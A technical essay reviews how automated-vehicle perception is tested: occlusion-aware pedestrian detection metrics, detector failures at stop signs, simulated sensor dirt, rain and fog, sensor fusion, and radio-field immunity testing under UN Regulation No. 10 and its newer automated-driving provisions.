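A parked car that hides someone from the waist down leaves v, the visible fraction of the person, at about 0.5. Benchmarks usually treat anything below 0.65 as heavy occlusion. Developers most often quote results for the "reasonable" subset, which contains only pedestrians with v of at least 0.65 and a height of at least 50 pixels. The headline score therefore excludes the person behind the parked car, however close they are to the automated vehicle. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for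 Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) shows a pedestrian directly in front of the vehicle whom this rule excludes.

The visible fraction also does not show what is hiding the person. Feifel and colleagues used pixel-by-pixel labels to sort the 2,549 pedestrians in the CityPersons validation set by cause. Objects hid 364 of them, other people hid 438, and a mixture of the two hid 130. The team split the remaining, clearly visible pedestrians into 348 in the foreground and 1,269 in the background. The dividing line was 22 m, the distance a car at 30 km/h needs to stop on a slippery road with some margin. The study gives miss rates only for the two visible groups, so it does not settle whether objects or other people cause more misses.

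Labelling images by hand is slow. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) instead assigns them to test groups automatically. It uses brightness to identify night scenes, for example, and identifies occlusion by checking whether a person's bounding box overlaps or is close to a vehicle's. This method is imprecise because the boxes also overlap when a fully visible person walks in front of a car. A simulator can measure occlusion exactly by rendering a scene with and without the obstacles and comparing how many of the person's pixels are visible.

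### Counting misses

A detector draws a box around each pedestrian it finds and gives the box a confidence value. Testers compare the box with the correct one by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU). An IoU of 0.5 or more usually counts as a match. Recall is the share of real pedestrians with a match, the miss rate is the share without one, and precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real pedestrian.

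Under this rule, a box around only the upper 45 percent of a person counts as both a miss and a false detection, even though a car might well brake in response. The strictness makes practical sense because a camera system that judges distance from a person's height in the image would place this person more than twice as far away as they are.

To calculate average precision, testers lower the confidence threshold step by step, plot precision against recall and measure the area under the curve. Pedestrian benchmarks often use the log-average miss rate instead, which is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine false-detection levels, from one per hundred images to one per image.

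Any such average depends on the mix of pedestrians in the test set. In the table, detector A's miss rates come from *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026), which measured them on KITTI. Detector B and the numbers of pedestrians are invented.

| Occlusion | Pedestrians | Missed by A | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 800 | 24 (3%) | 8 (1%) |
| Partly occluded | 100 | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
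| Largely occluded | 100 | 27 (27%) | 40 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 61 (6.1%) | 58 (5.8%) |

Detector B has a higher overall recall than detector A, 94.2 percent against 93.9 percent, but it misses 40 of the 100 largely occluded pedestrians, while A misses 27. B still scores higher overall because it does slightly better on the easy cases, which are eight times as numerous as the hard ones.

Averaging over thresholds also hides how a detector performs at the single threshold a car has to use. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors and looked for the threshold at which each missed the fewest foreground pedestrians. Seven still missed one of the 348 pedestrians, even when they accepted boxes with a confidence of just 0.01. At thresholds chosen this way, detectors also produced "ghost" boxes, which are unrelated to any pedestrian. The best type of detector produced 0.48 per image. Tracking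 objects over several images would remove some of these ghosts, but the study covers only single images.

### How much detection suffers

The miss rates of 3, 10 and 27 percent were measured under favourable conditions. Onyenweaku and colleagues trained the detector, YOLOv8x, on KITTI images and tested it on other KITTI images, all taken in daylight. When they ran a KITTI-trained detector on 350 street images from Lagos, its average precision fell from 0.88 to 0.45. A detector trained on CityPersons reached 0.74 on the same Lagos images. Much of the loss therefore came from the training data rather than the difficulty of the streets.

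Older detectors did worse on CityPersons. Feifel and colleagues list published log-average miss rates of about 9 to 11 percent on the "reasonable" subset and 33 to 53 percent under heavy occlusion. These figures can't be compared directly with the KITTI ones because the log-average includes operating points that allow very few false alarms.

Detection also depends on which part of the body is hidden. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, using labels that mark 17 points on the body as visible or hidden. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector ALFNet had a miss rate 31.7 percentage points higher for people whose left ankle was hidden than for those whose left ankle was visible. The difference was 22.4 points for the left hip and 4.4 points for the left eye. For Cascade R-CNN, the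 best of the eight, the difference for the ankle was 8.8 points.

This doesn't prove that detectors rely on seeing feet, because the labels also count an eye as hidden when a person in full view is facing away, whereas a hidden ankle often means that an object covers a good part of the body. Even so, the pattern is a concern on streets with parked cars, which hide the legs first and cover a larger share of a child's body than of an adult's. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults.

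The threshold changed the results more than occlusion did. Cascade R-CNN missed 1.2 percent of all pedestrians with no threshold and 10.8 percent at a threshold of 0.75. ALFNet's miss rate rose from 7.2 to 60.6 percent.

### Recognising that someone is partly hidden

Software that knows a detected person is partly hidden can treat that person's position as less certain or plan more cautiously. Onyenweaku and colleagues obtain this information from two distance estimates that a camera system can make without special training. The first uses the height of the person's box:

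z = f·S/h

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, S is a typical body height and h is the height of the box in pixels. For the second estimate, a neural network predicts the distance of every pixel, and the method takes the distance to the nearest surface inside the box.

For a person in full view, the two distance estimates roughly agree. In one KITTI image, they were 10.5 and 10.7 m. When a person is partly hidden, the detector still tends to draw a box around the whole body, so the first estimate stays about right, but the nearest surface in the box belongs to the obstacle. For a partly hidden pedestrian in the same image, the estimates were 20.8 and 13.6 m. Multiplying the nearest distance by the box height gives a score that is low for hidden people and requires neither f nor S.

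The score ranked a heavily occluded pedestrian as more hidden than a fully visible one in 90.9 percent of possible pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Distance does not explain the result, since the figure stayed between 89 and 93 percent within each distance band. For partly occluded pedestrians, the corresponding figure was 77.5 percent.

The method cannot score a pedestrian whom the detector misses, because there is no box to score. This applied to 27 percent of the largely occluded pedestrians in the KITTI test. The method's performance also depends on the camera. On a recording from a low-mounted camera on the team's own robot, the score did no better than flagging the smallest boxes. In its default setting, the distance network took more than six seconds per image on a laptop processor, and the team does not claim that the method runs in real time.

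### Five detectors and a stop sign

A detector can also find an object, but its confidence can rise too late. The earlier example, in which confidence rose slowly and then dropped again, comes from *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The study links the pass mark for detection to stopping distance.

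In the simulator CARLA, a car drives towards a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). Five detectors, YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR, process the camera images. At each distance, the researchers set any confidence value for the sign below 0.20 to zero, then average the five values. The average must reach 0.75 before the car is 25.55 m from the sign, which is the car's stopping distance on dry asphalt, and must not drop below 0.75 afterwards.

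This criterion is strict because if one detector sees nothing, the other four must average 0.94 for the group to pass. A car using the best of the five might therefore stop in time in a run that counts as a failure. But the criterion is lenient on rainy runs, which the researchers judged by the dry-road distance even though their formula gives about 51 m on wet asphalt. The formula also assumes braking at about 7 m/s² on a dry road, which is closer to an emergency stop than to the "comfortable" stop they describe.

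The first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of occlusion, for a total of 972 runs (3⁵ × 4). A second set of 1,056 runs used more extreme weather and more obstacles, including trees, graffiti and signs with altered colours. The table lists some of the failures that the researchers describe in detail, including one from a real car.

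| Conditions | Average confidence at stopping distance | Distance at which it reached 0.75 for good |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | about 0 | under 13.55 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Night with cloud, rain and fog, same ambulance | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Dusk with extreme rain and fog, tree | 0.70 | about 8 m |
| Clear day, altered sign | 0.40 | about 8 m |
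| Low sun and dense fog, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
| Real car at 25 mph, person in front of the sign | 0.00 | about 13 m |

A car that began to react at 13.55 m in the first case would stop 12 m past the sign. The study names fog and low sun as the most harmful weather, but in the three ambulance cases the ambulance accounts for most of the delay. Night, rain and fog added only another metre or two. Part of the delay from the ambulance may be unavoidable, because it may have hidden so much of the sign at 25 m that no detector could have read it. The study grades occlusion only as low, moderate or high, which is too coarse to show whether this happened.

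The researchers also tested whether disagreement between the detectors, measured as the standard deviation of their confidence values, could serve as a warning signal. It worked in a real drive at 10 mph. With a person standing partly in front of the sign, disagreement rose sharply as average confidence dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 at a distance of 10 m. Confidence recovered at about 7 m, just before the 6 m stopping distance.

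In the drive at 25 mph, disagreement among the detectors gave no warning because all five missed the stop sign until the car was too close to stop in time. The researchers point out that low confidence combined with low disagreement indicates a failure of the whole system. This is useful to a tester who knows where the sign is, but a car on the road would get the same readings on a street without a stop sign. The detectors may fail together partly because all five were trained on COCO, a collection of general photographs.

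The study reports that many of its 2,028 runs passed but not what share failed, so the results cannot be turned into a failure rate. It covers only one type of object and one kind of sensor. CARLA's images are also not photorealistic and lack motion blur. The two real drives show that similar failures occur outside the simulator, but not how often.

### Adding dirt and faults to recordings

Testers can imitate a covered sensor by altering recorded data. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, did this to create Occluded nuScenes from nuScenes, a set of city recordings from six cameras, five radars and a lidar. For the cameras, they added dirt patches and water droplets at opacities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, as well as scratches and blurred patches that look like haze. Their radar scripts switch off one of the five units, delete up to 99 percent of the points or shift points at random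 by a typical distance of 0.1 to 2 m. The lidar scripts delete points at random, on one side of the car, or within a cone of a chosen angle, such as 30, 60 or 90 degrees.

Equal steps in a blockage setting do not degrade the image equally. Kumar and colleagues compared the altered camera images with the originals using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. Dirt lowered the index by 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88 at the three opacities. Water lowered it by 0.28, 0.29 and 0.45, so the second level was barely worse than the first. A claim that a detector tolerates "level 2" blockage therefore means little without the type of blockage.

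The fault injection toolkit from Possenti and colleagues covers a wider range of problems and sorts them by root cause. The table's right-hand column combines the checks they suggest for each class.

| Class | Example | Routines | How a system might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cracked lens, ageing lidar laser | 26 | Health monitoring of each sensor |
| Environmental | Mud on the sensor window, fog | 34 | Health monitoring of each sensor |
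| Calibration | Camera knocked out of alignment | 9 | Comparing the sensors with one another |
| Software | Frozen or late images | 16 | Checking timestamps and image order |
| Synergistic | Cracked lens that lets in moisture | 9 | Checks for single faults may miss it |

In the toolkit, each fault lasts for several consecutive images, and mud keeps the same pattern throughout. Software can recognise mud by its unchanging pattern only while the car is moving, because the whole view stays the same when the car is standing still in front of a wall. The toolkit labels every altered image, so testers can measure how many faults a blockage detector notices and how quickly.

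A dirt detector cannot detect some faults. A frozen camera, for example, keeps delivering its last good image, which is clean and sharp. The toolkit can also delay images by up to eight frames, or 0.8 s for a camera recording ten images a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 11 m in that time.

### Producing rain and fog

Physical tests put real water or fog between the sensor and the target. They avoid the guesswork of altered images, but the rain may be unrealistic. In 2020 the National Physical Laboratory found no weather facility able to control the distribution of rain or drop size.

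Most rain tests still describe their conditions by intensity in millimetres per hour, according to *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026). Operators set the intensity by changing the water flow, the nozzles or the number of spray layers. One earlier test compared cameras, lidar and radar at 16 and 98 mm/h. In another, the operators calculated the intensity from the flow and the floor area instead of measuring it, and changing the nozzles also changed the drops. Lidar results from such tests show inconsistent trends that intensity alone cannot explain.

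A simplified calculation shows why drop size matters. Suppose all drops have radius r and fall at speed u, and the rain intensity is R. The drops in each cubic metre of air then block a total area of

A = 3R/(4·r·u)

Two laboratories could both report a rainfall intensity of 98 mm/h and test very different conditions, because drop size also affects how much light the rain blocks. At the same intensity, smaller drops block more light because they have more surface area for their volume and fall more slowly, which keeps them in the air longer. At 98 mm/h, drops 2 mm across falling at 6.5 m/s would let through about 73 percent of a lidar's light on the round trip to a target 50 m away. Drops 1 mm across falling at 4 m/s would let through only about 36 percent.

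Better measurement reduces the problem. The French research platform Cerema uses rain gauges and instruments that record the range of drop sizes. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) builds on recordings from the German outdoor track CARISSMA, where mobile sprinklers produced rain and targets stood 10 to 112 m from the sensors. The team recorded drop sizes, wind and visibility as well as rain intensity, and compared the artificial rain with natural rain and with a standard formula for natural rain's drop sizes.

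The usual measure of fog is visibility, the distance at which an object's contrast falls to a set share of its clear-air value. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic data set, uses a 5 percent limit and includes fog with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. Possenti and colleagues use a 2 percent limit, under which the densest of these fogs would have a visibility of 65 m. Fog affects lidar more than this figure suggests, because the light must travel out and back. If 5 percent of the light gets through 50 m of fog, an echo from that distance has 0.25 percent of its clear-air strength.

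*FogDrive* leaves its radar data unchanged, because the waves of a 77 GHz radar are about 4 mm long, at least a hundred times the size of a fog droplet, and pass through fog with almost no loss. Kumar and colleagues, in contrast, scatter radar points at random to imitate both heavy rain and fog. Leaving the data unchanged is more physically accurate for fog, but not for rain, whose drops are large enough to weaken the signal.

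### What a second sensor recovers

The best argument for sensor fusion is that radar keeps working in fog while lidar degrades. Low sun is a similar case, since it can blind a camera without affecting the radar's distance measurements.

It is harder to establish how much performance fusion preserves. Kumar and colleagues ran three models on their altered data. BEVFusion, which can combine cameras and lidar, lost 14.1 percent of its score for detecting objects. BEVCar, which combines cameras and radar, lost 15.2 percent for mapping the road, and SimpleBEV lost 27.6 percent for outlining vehicles. These results do not support ranking the three by robustness, because each model performed a different task and Kumar and colleagues do not specify the type or severity of the blockage in the comparison. A fair test would run one model on one task at the same level of dirt, with and without the second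 sensor.

The three results show at least that combining sensors did not prevent losses. An extra input also does not always count as a second sensor. When Onyenweaku and colleagues gave their detector a distance map that another network had computed from the same camera image, average precision on KITTI fell by 0.023. The map added that network's errors but no independent measurement.

Possenti and colleagues argue that redundancy is weakest against calibration, software and combined faults. A camera that has turned by one degree places a pedestrian 50 m away almost 0.9 m to the side, even though its images look normal. Giving more weight to the clearer sensor does not correct this error. The system has to detect that the two sensors give different positions for the same objects and work out which sensor has moved.

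### Do artificial dirt and weather resemble the real thing?

These tests simulate dirt in software, and a detector might perform much better or worse with real mud, which has thickness, dries, cracks and runs in the wind.

The published checks on Occluded nuScenes do not show whether its alterations are realistic. Kumar and colleagues inspected samples by eye, confirmed that higher settings caused more damage and showed that the three models performed worse on the altered data. The drop in performance is not evidence of realism, because a model would also perform worse on images covered with random squares. The team describes the alterations as approximations.

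Some simplifications clearly matter. The lidar routine for fog and heavy rain deletes every point with equal probability, whereas fog removes distant points first. Fog also adds false echoes close to the sensor, as the simulated dense fog in *FogDrive* shows. A model could therefore pass the deletion test by relying on the distant points that survive, and then fail in real fog. The radar routine switches off a newly chosen unit in each frame, whereas a broken radar remains broken from one frame to the next. Software that keeps track of objects for a second or two could fill the shifting gaps far more easily than a permanent one.

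Possenti and colleagues weaken lidar echoes with distance, which is closer to the physics, but they have not calibrated their severity levels against degraded sensors. They plan to compare their routines with real rain and snow in the Boreas recordings, which they use for their examples. Until then, they advise reading the results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures.

More evidence is available for weather. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) cites earlier work that tested synthetic fog by measuring performance on real roads, which is a much stronger check than visual inspection. For rendered rain, it cites work that relied on people's judgements of the images, which may not match what a detector responds to. The study uses edited KITTI images, with 103 versions of each scene covering single weather effects and combinations of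 two or three. Every object stays in the same place, so any change in detection must come from the edit. Real weather doesn't allow such a clean comparison because traffic and light change along with the rain.

Altered data are therefore good for finding weaknesses and for comparing two versions of the same software, provided the difference is large.

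## Radio-field immunity tests on whole vehicles

Testers can add dirt or fog to a recording, but they need a real car to see how a strong radio field affects its wiring. They put the complete car in an anechoic chamber and aim an antenna at it. The international standard ISO 11451 describes this method, and its companion ISO 11452 covers tests of single components. UN Regulation No. 10 draws on these methods and sets the field strengths that a vehicle must withstand for approval.

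### A test run

The car stands on rollers with its wheels turning at 50 km/h. The cruise control, if there is one, holds the speed. Equipment the driver can leave on, such as headlights and wipers, is running. Testers work through the frequencies from 20 to 2,000 MHz (wavelengths from 15 m down to 15 cm) under the version of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 10* (2019) that took effect in October 2019. A wire picks up a radio field best when it is about half a wavelength long, so a 1.5 m cable is most exposed near 100 MHz and a 15 cm lead near 1,000 MHz. A car contains wires of many lengths, and nobody can tell in advance which frequency will cause trouble.

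With the chamber empty, testers find the transmitter power that produces the required field at a reference point, then apply the same power with the car in place. A measurement next to the car would be misleading because the metal body distorts the field. Interference Technology's *UNECE Regulation 10 vehicle radiated emissions immunity testing* explains an earlier version of the test. For a passenger car, the reference point is 1 m above the floor and 1 m behind the front axle, and the antenna stands at least 2 m from it.

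The required field is 30 V/m in more than 90 percent of the frequency range and at least 25 V/m across the whole range. By the formula in the first section, producing 30 V/m at a distance of 2 m requires transmitter power multiplied by antenna gain to equal 120 W.

Up to 800 MHz, the strength of the field rises and falls 1,000 times a second. Above that, the field comes in 577 µs pulses, one every 4,600 µs, much like the signal of a GSM mobile phone. Electronic circuits often respond more to these changes in strength than to the radio wave itself, so a pulsed field can add a false signal even when a steady field would have no noticeable effect. Testers hold each frequency for at least 2 s, or longer if a system needs more time to complete a cycle.

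Approval requires only that nothing goes wrong at the required level, but engineers developing a car also want to know the margin above it. *Methodology to Validate the Radiated Immunity of Sophisticated Automotive Autonomous Systems* (Bedjiah, Klingler and colleagues, 2025), a study involving the carmaker Stellantis, describes the usual procedure. At each frequency, testers raise the field until something fails, search for the lowest level that causes the fault, and identify the faulty component before moving to the next frequency. They then plot the lowest levels against frequency to produce a susceptibility curve.

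If the manufacturer submits an accredited laboratory's measurements for the whole frequency range, the regulation allows the approval testers to check only selected frequencies, and it suggests 16. At 2 s per frequency, the car is exposed to the field for about half a minute.

The antenna normally faces the front of the car, so the rear receives a weaker field. If the antenna is 3 m from the reference point, a camera on the tailgate 2.7 m behind that point receives only about 16 V/m by the free-space formula. Testers turn the car round if most of the relevant electronics are in its rear half, but that rule is little help for a robotaxi that has sensors on every side.

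### Failure criteria

The regulation protects "immunity-related functions", which include steering, braking and engine control, airbags, lights and the data network that connects them. The table lists some of the failure criteria in the 2019 version.

| State of the car | What testers watch | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels turning at 50 km/h | Speed | It changes by more than 10 percent |
| Wheels turning at 50 km/h | Brakes, with the pedal released | The car brakes or its stop lights come on |
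| Wheels turning at 50 km/h | Camera-based mirrors | The display disappears or freezes |
| Wheels turning at 50 km/h | Dashboard | An unexpected warning appears |
| Standing still, brake pedal pressed | Stop lights | They go out |
| Standing still, brake pedal pressed | Brakes | The warning lamp lights and the brakes stop working |

A car that brakes for no reason, as it might after detecting a false object, would fail these criteria. The criteria would not reveal a missed object, because the chamber contains no pedestrian for the emergency braking system to detect. For functions outside the table, the manufacturer and the test laboratory agree on the conditions. If a system will not operate in the chamber, the manufacturer may instead submit a report or other evidence, which stays in the approval file.

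A car can also pass if one of its receivers stops working while the test signal is in the band the receiver is built to receive. The main civilian GPS signal is at 1,575 MHz, within the test range, so a car can lose its satellite position at that frequency and still pass. This exemption is reasonable because a 30 V/m field is more than seven million times as strong as the satellite signal's, but it means a pass is not evidence that the car can resist jamming.

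Interference Technology reports that when a fault appears, some laboratories simply fail the car, while others repeat the frequencies to make sure that the field was the cause. Without repeating them, a laboratory could mistake a system's routine reset for a failure. Some laboratories also measure the field level at which the fault occurs.

### Component tests

In tests under ISO 11452, engineers expose a single control unit, sensor or actuator and its cables to electromagnetic disturbance on a bench. UN Regulation No. 10 allows several methods of producing the disturbance and sets a level for each.

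| Method | How it works | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Free field | An antenna irradiates the component in an absorbing chamber | 30 V/m |
| TEM cell | A metal enclosure guides a nearly uniform wave past the component | 75 V/m |
| Stripline, 150 mm | A field forms between a metal strip and a plate | 60 V/m |
| Stripline, 800 mm | The same, with a wider gap | 15 V/m |
| Bulk current injection | A clamp drives current directly into the cables | 60 mA |

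Field strength alone does not show which method is most severe, because the same field strength can drive very different currents through the component in each set-up. A supplier can run these tests before the car exists, but the component may receive a different amount of energy without the car's bodywork, earthing and cable routes.

A carmaker can gain approval without any whole-vehicle test if it shows that all the relevant components have their own approval and that it has installed them according to the conditions of those approvals.

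### An implausible world

A car in a test chamber produces contradictory sensor data. Its wheel sensors measure 50 km/h, but the camera records a motionless wall, the accelerometers register no bends or bumps, and the satellite receiver picks up no signal. Safety software compares such data and switches an automated function off when they conflict. The test then continues with the function inactive, so it cannot reveal whether the radio field would make the function fail.

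Better self-monitoring is useful on the road but makes chamber tests harder, because the system can recognise that its surroundings are artificial. Bedjiah and colleagues expect future systems to do this even more reliably. If a function drops out during a test, engineers also have to work out whether the radio field or the scenery caused it. A control run with the transmitter off helps, provided that the scene is exactly repeatable.

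### Imitating the road

In the Swedish project eVAMS, which ran from March 2016 to September 2017, Volvo Cars, the research institute RISE and the company Provinn tried to build a road scene that would keep a car's driver-assistance functions switched on. They used a 2016 Volvo XC90 with adaptive cruise control, a lane keeping aid and Pilot Assist, which steers the car along its lane (Toss, Bergqvist and colleagues, 2017, *EMC VAlidation of Multiple Sensor systems*).

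A projector on the roof showed a film of a road on a paper screen over the bonnet. The projector sat in a shielded box with a conductive glass window to protect it from the radio field. In front of the car, a corner reflector (a metal shape that sends radar waves straight back) moved in and out of the lane, and the radar detected it as another vehicle. Rubber bands on the steering wheel supplied the resistance that the car was designed to detect from a driver's hands.

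The scene was convincing enough for all three functions to intervene in a repeatable pattern. With the cruise control set to 70 km/h and the reflector on a 20 s cycle, the car repeatedly slowed to about 35 km/h and sped up again to about 60 km/h. Pilot Assist turned the steering wheel to follow the projected lane.

The irradiation runs tested less of the car, because the cruise control was set to 50 km/h, below the speed at which the lane keeping aid becomes active. The team covered 20 to 200 MHz and 230 to 800 MHz, applying each frequency for 4 s, half of that time with a steady field and half with a modulated one. If the reflector kept its 20 s cycle, each cycle spanned five frequencies, so the car was exposed to some of them only while braking and to others only while speeding up. Toss and colleagues report that they irradiated the car successfully, but their description of the runs gives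 no field strength and mentions no faults, so the project demonstrated the simulated surroundings more than the car's immunity.

The team also tried an electronic target simulator from Rohde & Schwarz. The simulator records the signal from the car's radar, delays and weakens it, and sends it back. It produced up to two echoes, one of which could approach or recede independently of the other. Engineers can use it to simulate a car ahead braking or pulling away without moving anything in the chamber. Read-out tools in the car showed that the radar identified the echoes as intended.

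The team recorded satellite navigation signals during a 15-minute drive from central Gothenburg to Volvo's site in Torslanda and replayed them in the chamber. The navigation system needed a cold start before the replay because it had stored its previous location and satellite data. A second instrument generated artificial satellite signals for a route drawn on a map and could add disturbances such as reflections from buildings.

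Such scenery gets harder to build with every additional sensor. According to Bedjiah and colleagues, existing facilities cannot stimulate several complex sensors, such as lidars and inertial units, realistically and in sync. For the Waymo system described in the first section, a complete scene would have to stimulate 23 sensors at once and respond to the car's movements. In eVAMS, the reflector followed a fixed timetable, so the gap did not widen when the car braked. Cruise control tolerated this, but an automated driving system that checks its braking against the measured distance might not.

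### Testing each component in place

Bedjiah and colleagues avoid the scenery altogether. Their method, On-Vehicle Component Validation, leaves the hardware in the car as it is and replaces the software with test programs. The test has three steps:

1. The control unit sends known data to its diagnostic link. If the data change or stop when the field is on, the control unit or the link is at fault.
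2. The control unit passes on whatever it receives from a sensor. The testers give the sensor a simple stimulus and compare the output and its delay with what they expect.
3. The control unit sends known commands to an actuator, and the testers check whether it responds correctly and on time.

None of these steps depends on a plausible road scene, so the sensors do not need synchronised inputs. The method also finds weaknesses that the usual procedure misses at first. If two components fail at the same frequency, the usual procedure reveals only the one that fails at the lower field strength. The carmaker sends that component back to the supplier and discovers the second weakness only when repeating the test with the improved part.

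The method assumes that unchanged hardware picks up interference in the same way whatever software it runs, and that the test programs activate all the chips in a component thoroughly enough to cover anything the final software might do. The test programs leave out digital filtering, which could hide errors, so that the result represents the worst case.

To check the method, the team built its own sensor, control unit and actuator from small single-board computers, with optical fibres in place of the real sensing element and moving part. These units worked without faults in the field, so the team fitted wire loops to the sensor and actuator to make them fail. It then tested the units from 200 to 400 MHz at up to 100 V/m, first on a bench and then in a car, and repeated both tests with the usual procedure. To find the thresholds, it changed the field in steps of 1 dB, or about 12 percent.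 The table shows the bands, in MHz, in which faults occurred.

| Place | Sensor tested separately | Actuator tested separately | Whole chain, usual procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | 254–268, 336–346 | 200–214, 236–266, 294–326 | 200–212, 236–268, 294–346 |
| Car | 222–252, 328–356 | 200–204, 236–252, 288–306, 360–364 | 200–204, 224–270, 288–308, 332–364 |

The two procedures agree over most of the range, and Bedjiah and colleagues conclude that the new one works. However, it missed some faults that the usual one found. On the bench, the whole chain failed between 326 and 336 MHz, where neither component had failed when tested separately. The same happened in the car between 252 and 270 MHz.

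The limits of the tests may explain these discrepancies. A fault disappears from the list if its threshold rises just above 100 V/m, the highest level tested. In the car, an operator also had to watch for faults by eye, and the team thinks the operator may have missed some between 260 and 266 MHz. The largest reported difference between the two procedures is 2.3 dB, just within the measurement uncertainty of 2.38 dB. With that uncertainty, a measured threshold of 30 V/m could correspond to a true value anywhere from about 23 to 39 V/m.

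The sensor's lower fault band ran from 254 to 268 MHz on the bench and from 222 to 252 MHz in the car, with no overlap. At 240 MHz, the sensor would have passed a bench test but failed in the car. This weakens the case for approving a vehicle on component results alone.

The results also show that checking only selected frequencies can miss faults. Of the 16 frequencies suggested in UN Regulation No. 10, only 230, 280 and 380 MHz lie in the tested range. None of these falls in a band where the whole chain failed on the bench, and only 230 MHz falls in one where it failed in the car. Some of these faults may occur only above the 30 V/m that the regulation requires, but narrow fault bands can occur at lower levels too.

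The trial covered a tenth of the regulation's frequency range and used no production sensors. Applying the method to real cars would require suppliers to write test programs for units that carmakers now treat as black boxes. The method would still not test the automated function as a whole, because it can detect that a radar reports a wrong distance but cannot show whether the fusion software would have accepted that distance or whether the car would have braked in time.

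### Feeding in recorded data

Testers can also supply the driving computer with recorded or simulated sensor output, which requires no projector or moving reflector. If the data are consistent, the automated driving system stays active, and engineers can compare its decisions with the field on and off.

Feeding data directly into the computer leaves the sensors untested, along with the cables that normally connect them to it. The satellite replay in eVAMS avoided this problem because the recorded signal entered through the car's own receiver. Doing the same for cameras and lidars would again require scenery. The equipment that feeds in the data must also not pick up the field, which is one reason Bedjiah and colleagues used optical fibres for their links.

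A recording does not react to braking, so the wheel speed may stop matching the recorded scene, and the plausibility check may then switch the system off. A simulation that reacts to the car's commands would solve this but would need more equipment. It seems sensible to test the real sensors in the car separately and use a data feed to exercise the computer.

### From a steady 50 km/h to the "Active ADS Mode"

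The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the 07 series of amendments to Regulation No. 10 in November 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs' entry on the *Proposal for a 07 series of amendments* (2024). The amendments took effect in June 2025. The main technical changes, according to Applus+ Laboratories' *Key Changes in ECE R.10 Revision 007* (2025), are that immunity tests now extend to 6 GHz, some frequency bands include pulses that resemble radar signals, and component tests may also use a reverberation chamber. This is a metal room that reflects the field so that it reaches the component from many directions. Many laboratories lack the amplifiers and antennas for the higher frequencies.

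The range still ends far below the 77 GHz of car radars, so the test does not cover overlapping radar signals.

The 07 series also introduced failure criteria for automated driving systems. According to Applus+ IDIADA's *New Series 07 of Amendments to UN R10 Regulation on Electromagnetic Compatibility* (2025), a vehicle must remain in a safe mode during the immunity test. This wording leaves open whether the system must keep driving, since stopping the car in response to interference might also count as safe. In November 2025 the forum adopted a supplement that added the missing criteria for the brake test (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025).

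The forum adopted Supplement 3 in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the *Proposal for a Supplement 3 to the 07 series of amendments* (2026), the supplement adds functions of the automated driving system to the list of immunity-related functions and creates a test condition called "Active ADS Mode", whose failure criteria include requirements on the system's operational state. An April draft on GlobalAutoRegs, the *Proposal for a revised Supplement to the 07 series of amendments* (2026), explicitly requires the system to be operational during the test. It permits other methods if the system cannot function in the laboratory and the approval authority agrees.

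The exception could easily become the norm because it is so hard to keep such a system active in a chamber. A further proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises as *Proposal for Conducting the ADS Active Test Specified in Annex 6*, includes versions of all the approaches described above. The right-hand column gives the main weakness of each option.

| Option in the proposal | What it can miss |
|---|---|
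| Simulated inputs keep representative functions active | Faults in sensors whose inputs the laboratory cannot simulate |
| Modified software allows the system to start in the chamber | Faults in any checks that the modification disables |
| The manufacturer relies on component or subsystem tests | Effects of the car's own wiring and bodywork |
| The car drives steadily with the system inactive | Wrong driving decisions |
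| Recorded or simulated data replace the sensor output | Faults in the sensors |

The weakest option is the test with an inactive system. A car passes if no communication error, control unit malfunction, freeze, shutdown or system malfunction occurs. These criteria can detect that a computer has crashed, but not that it would have driven the car into a pedestrian. Approval on this basis would therefore add little to the older test's results, while approval based on simulated inputs would be considerably more informative. Anyone who relies on a certificate needs to know which option was used.

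Another proposal would give manufacturers and laboratories more freedom by treating the test tables as guidance they could extend or amend to suit the vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the *Proposal to introduce provisions concerning "functional test configuration"*. The proposal would also add a brake test with the automated driving system active. Some freedom is unavoidable because a driverless shuttle and a motorway pilot perform different tasks. But if each manufacturer negotiates its own conditions, two cars can pass the same regulation after quite different tests.

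According to Applus+ IDIADA, countries may refuse approvals under earlier series of Regulation No. 10 only if the approvals date from 1 September 2029 or later. Until then, the regulation by itself does not require manufacturers to run the new test. Work on an 08 series has begun, and GlobalAutoRegs gives April 2027 as the date for a formal proposal.

### Faults found and fields on real roads

There is very little public evidence about faults in production vehicles. The faults in the Stellantis study came from loops the team had deliberately added, and the eVAMS team reports no faults. Carmakers and suppliers test far more than the regulation requires, but they normally keep the results private. Nor can we use approvals to calculate a failure rate for automated driving systems in radio fields, because carmakers repair cars that fail in development and submit them for the official test only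 when they expect them to pass.

The formula from the first section gives the distance at which a transmitter produces 30 V/m, which makes it easier to judge whether that level is realistic. The table uses assumed values for the product of power and gain.

| Transmitter | Power times gain | Distance at which the field is 30 V/m |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone | 1 W | 0.2 m |
| Two-way radio on a passing van | 80 W | 1.6 m |
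| Broadcast transmitter | 100 kW | 58 m |
| Airport radar, during a pulse, in the main beam | 2.5 GW | 9 km |

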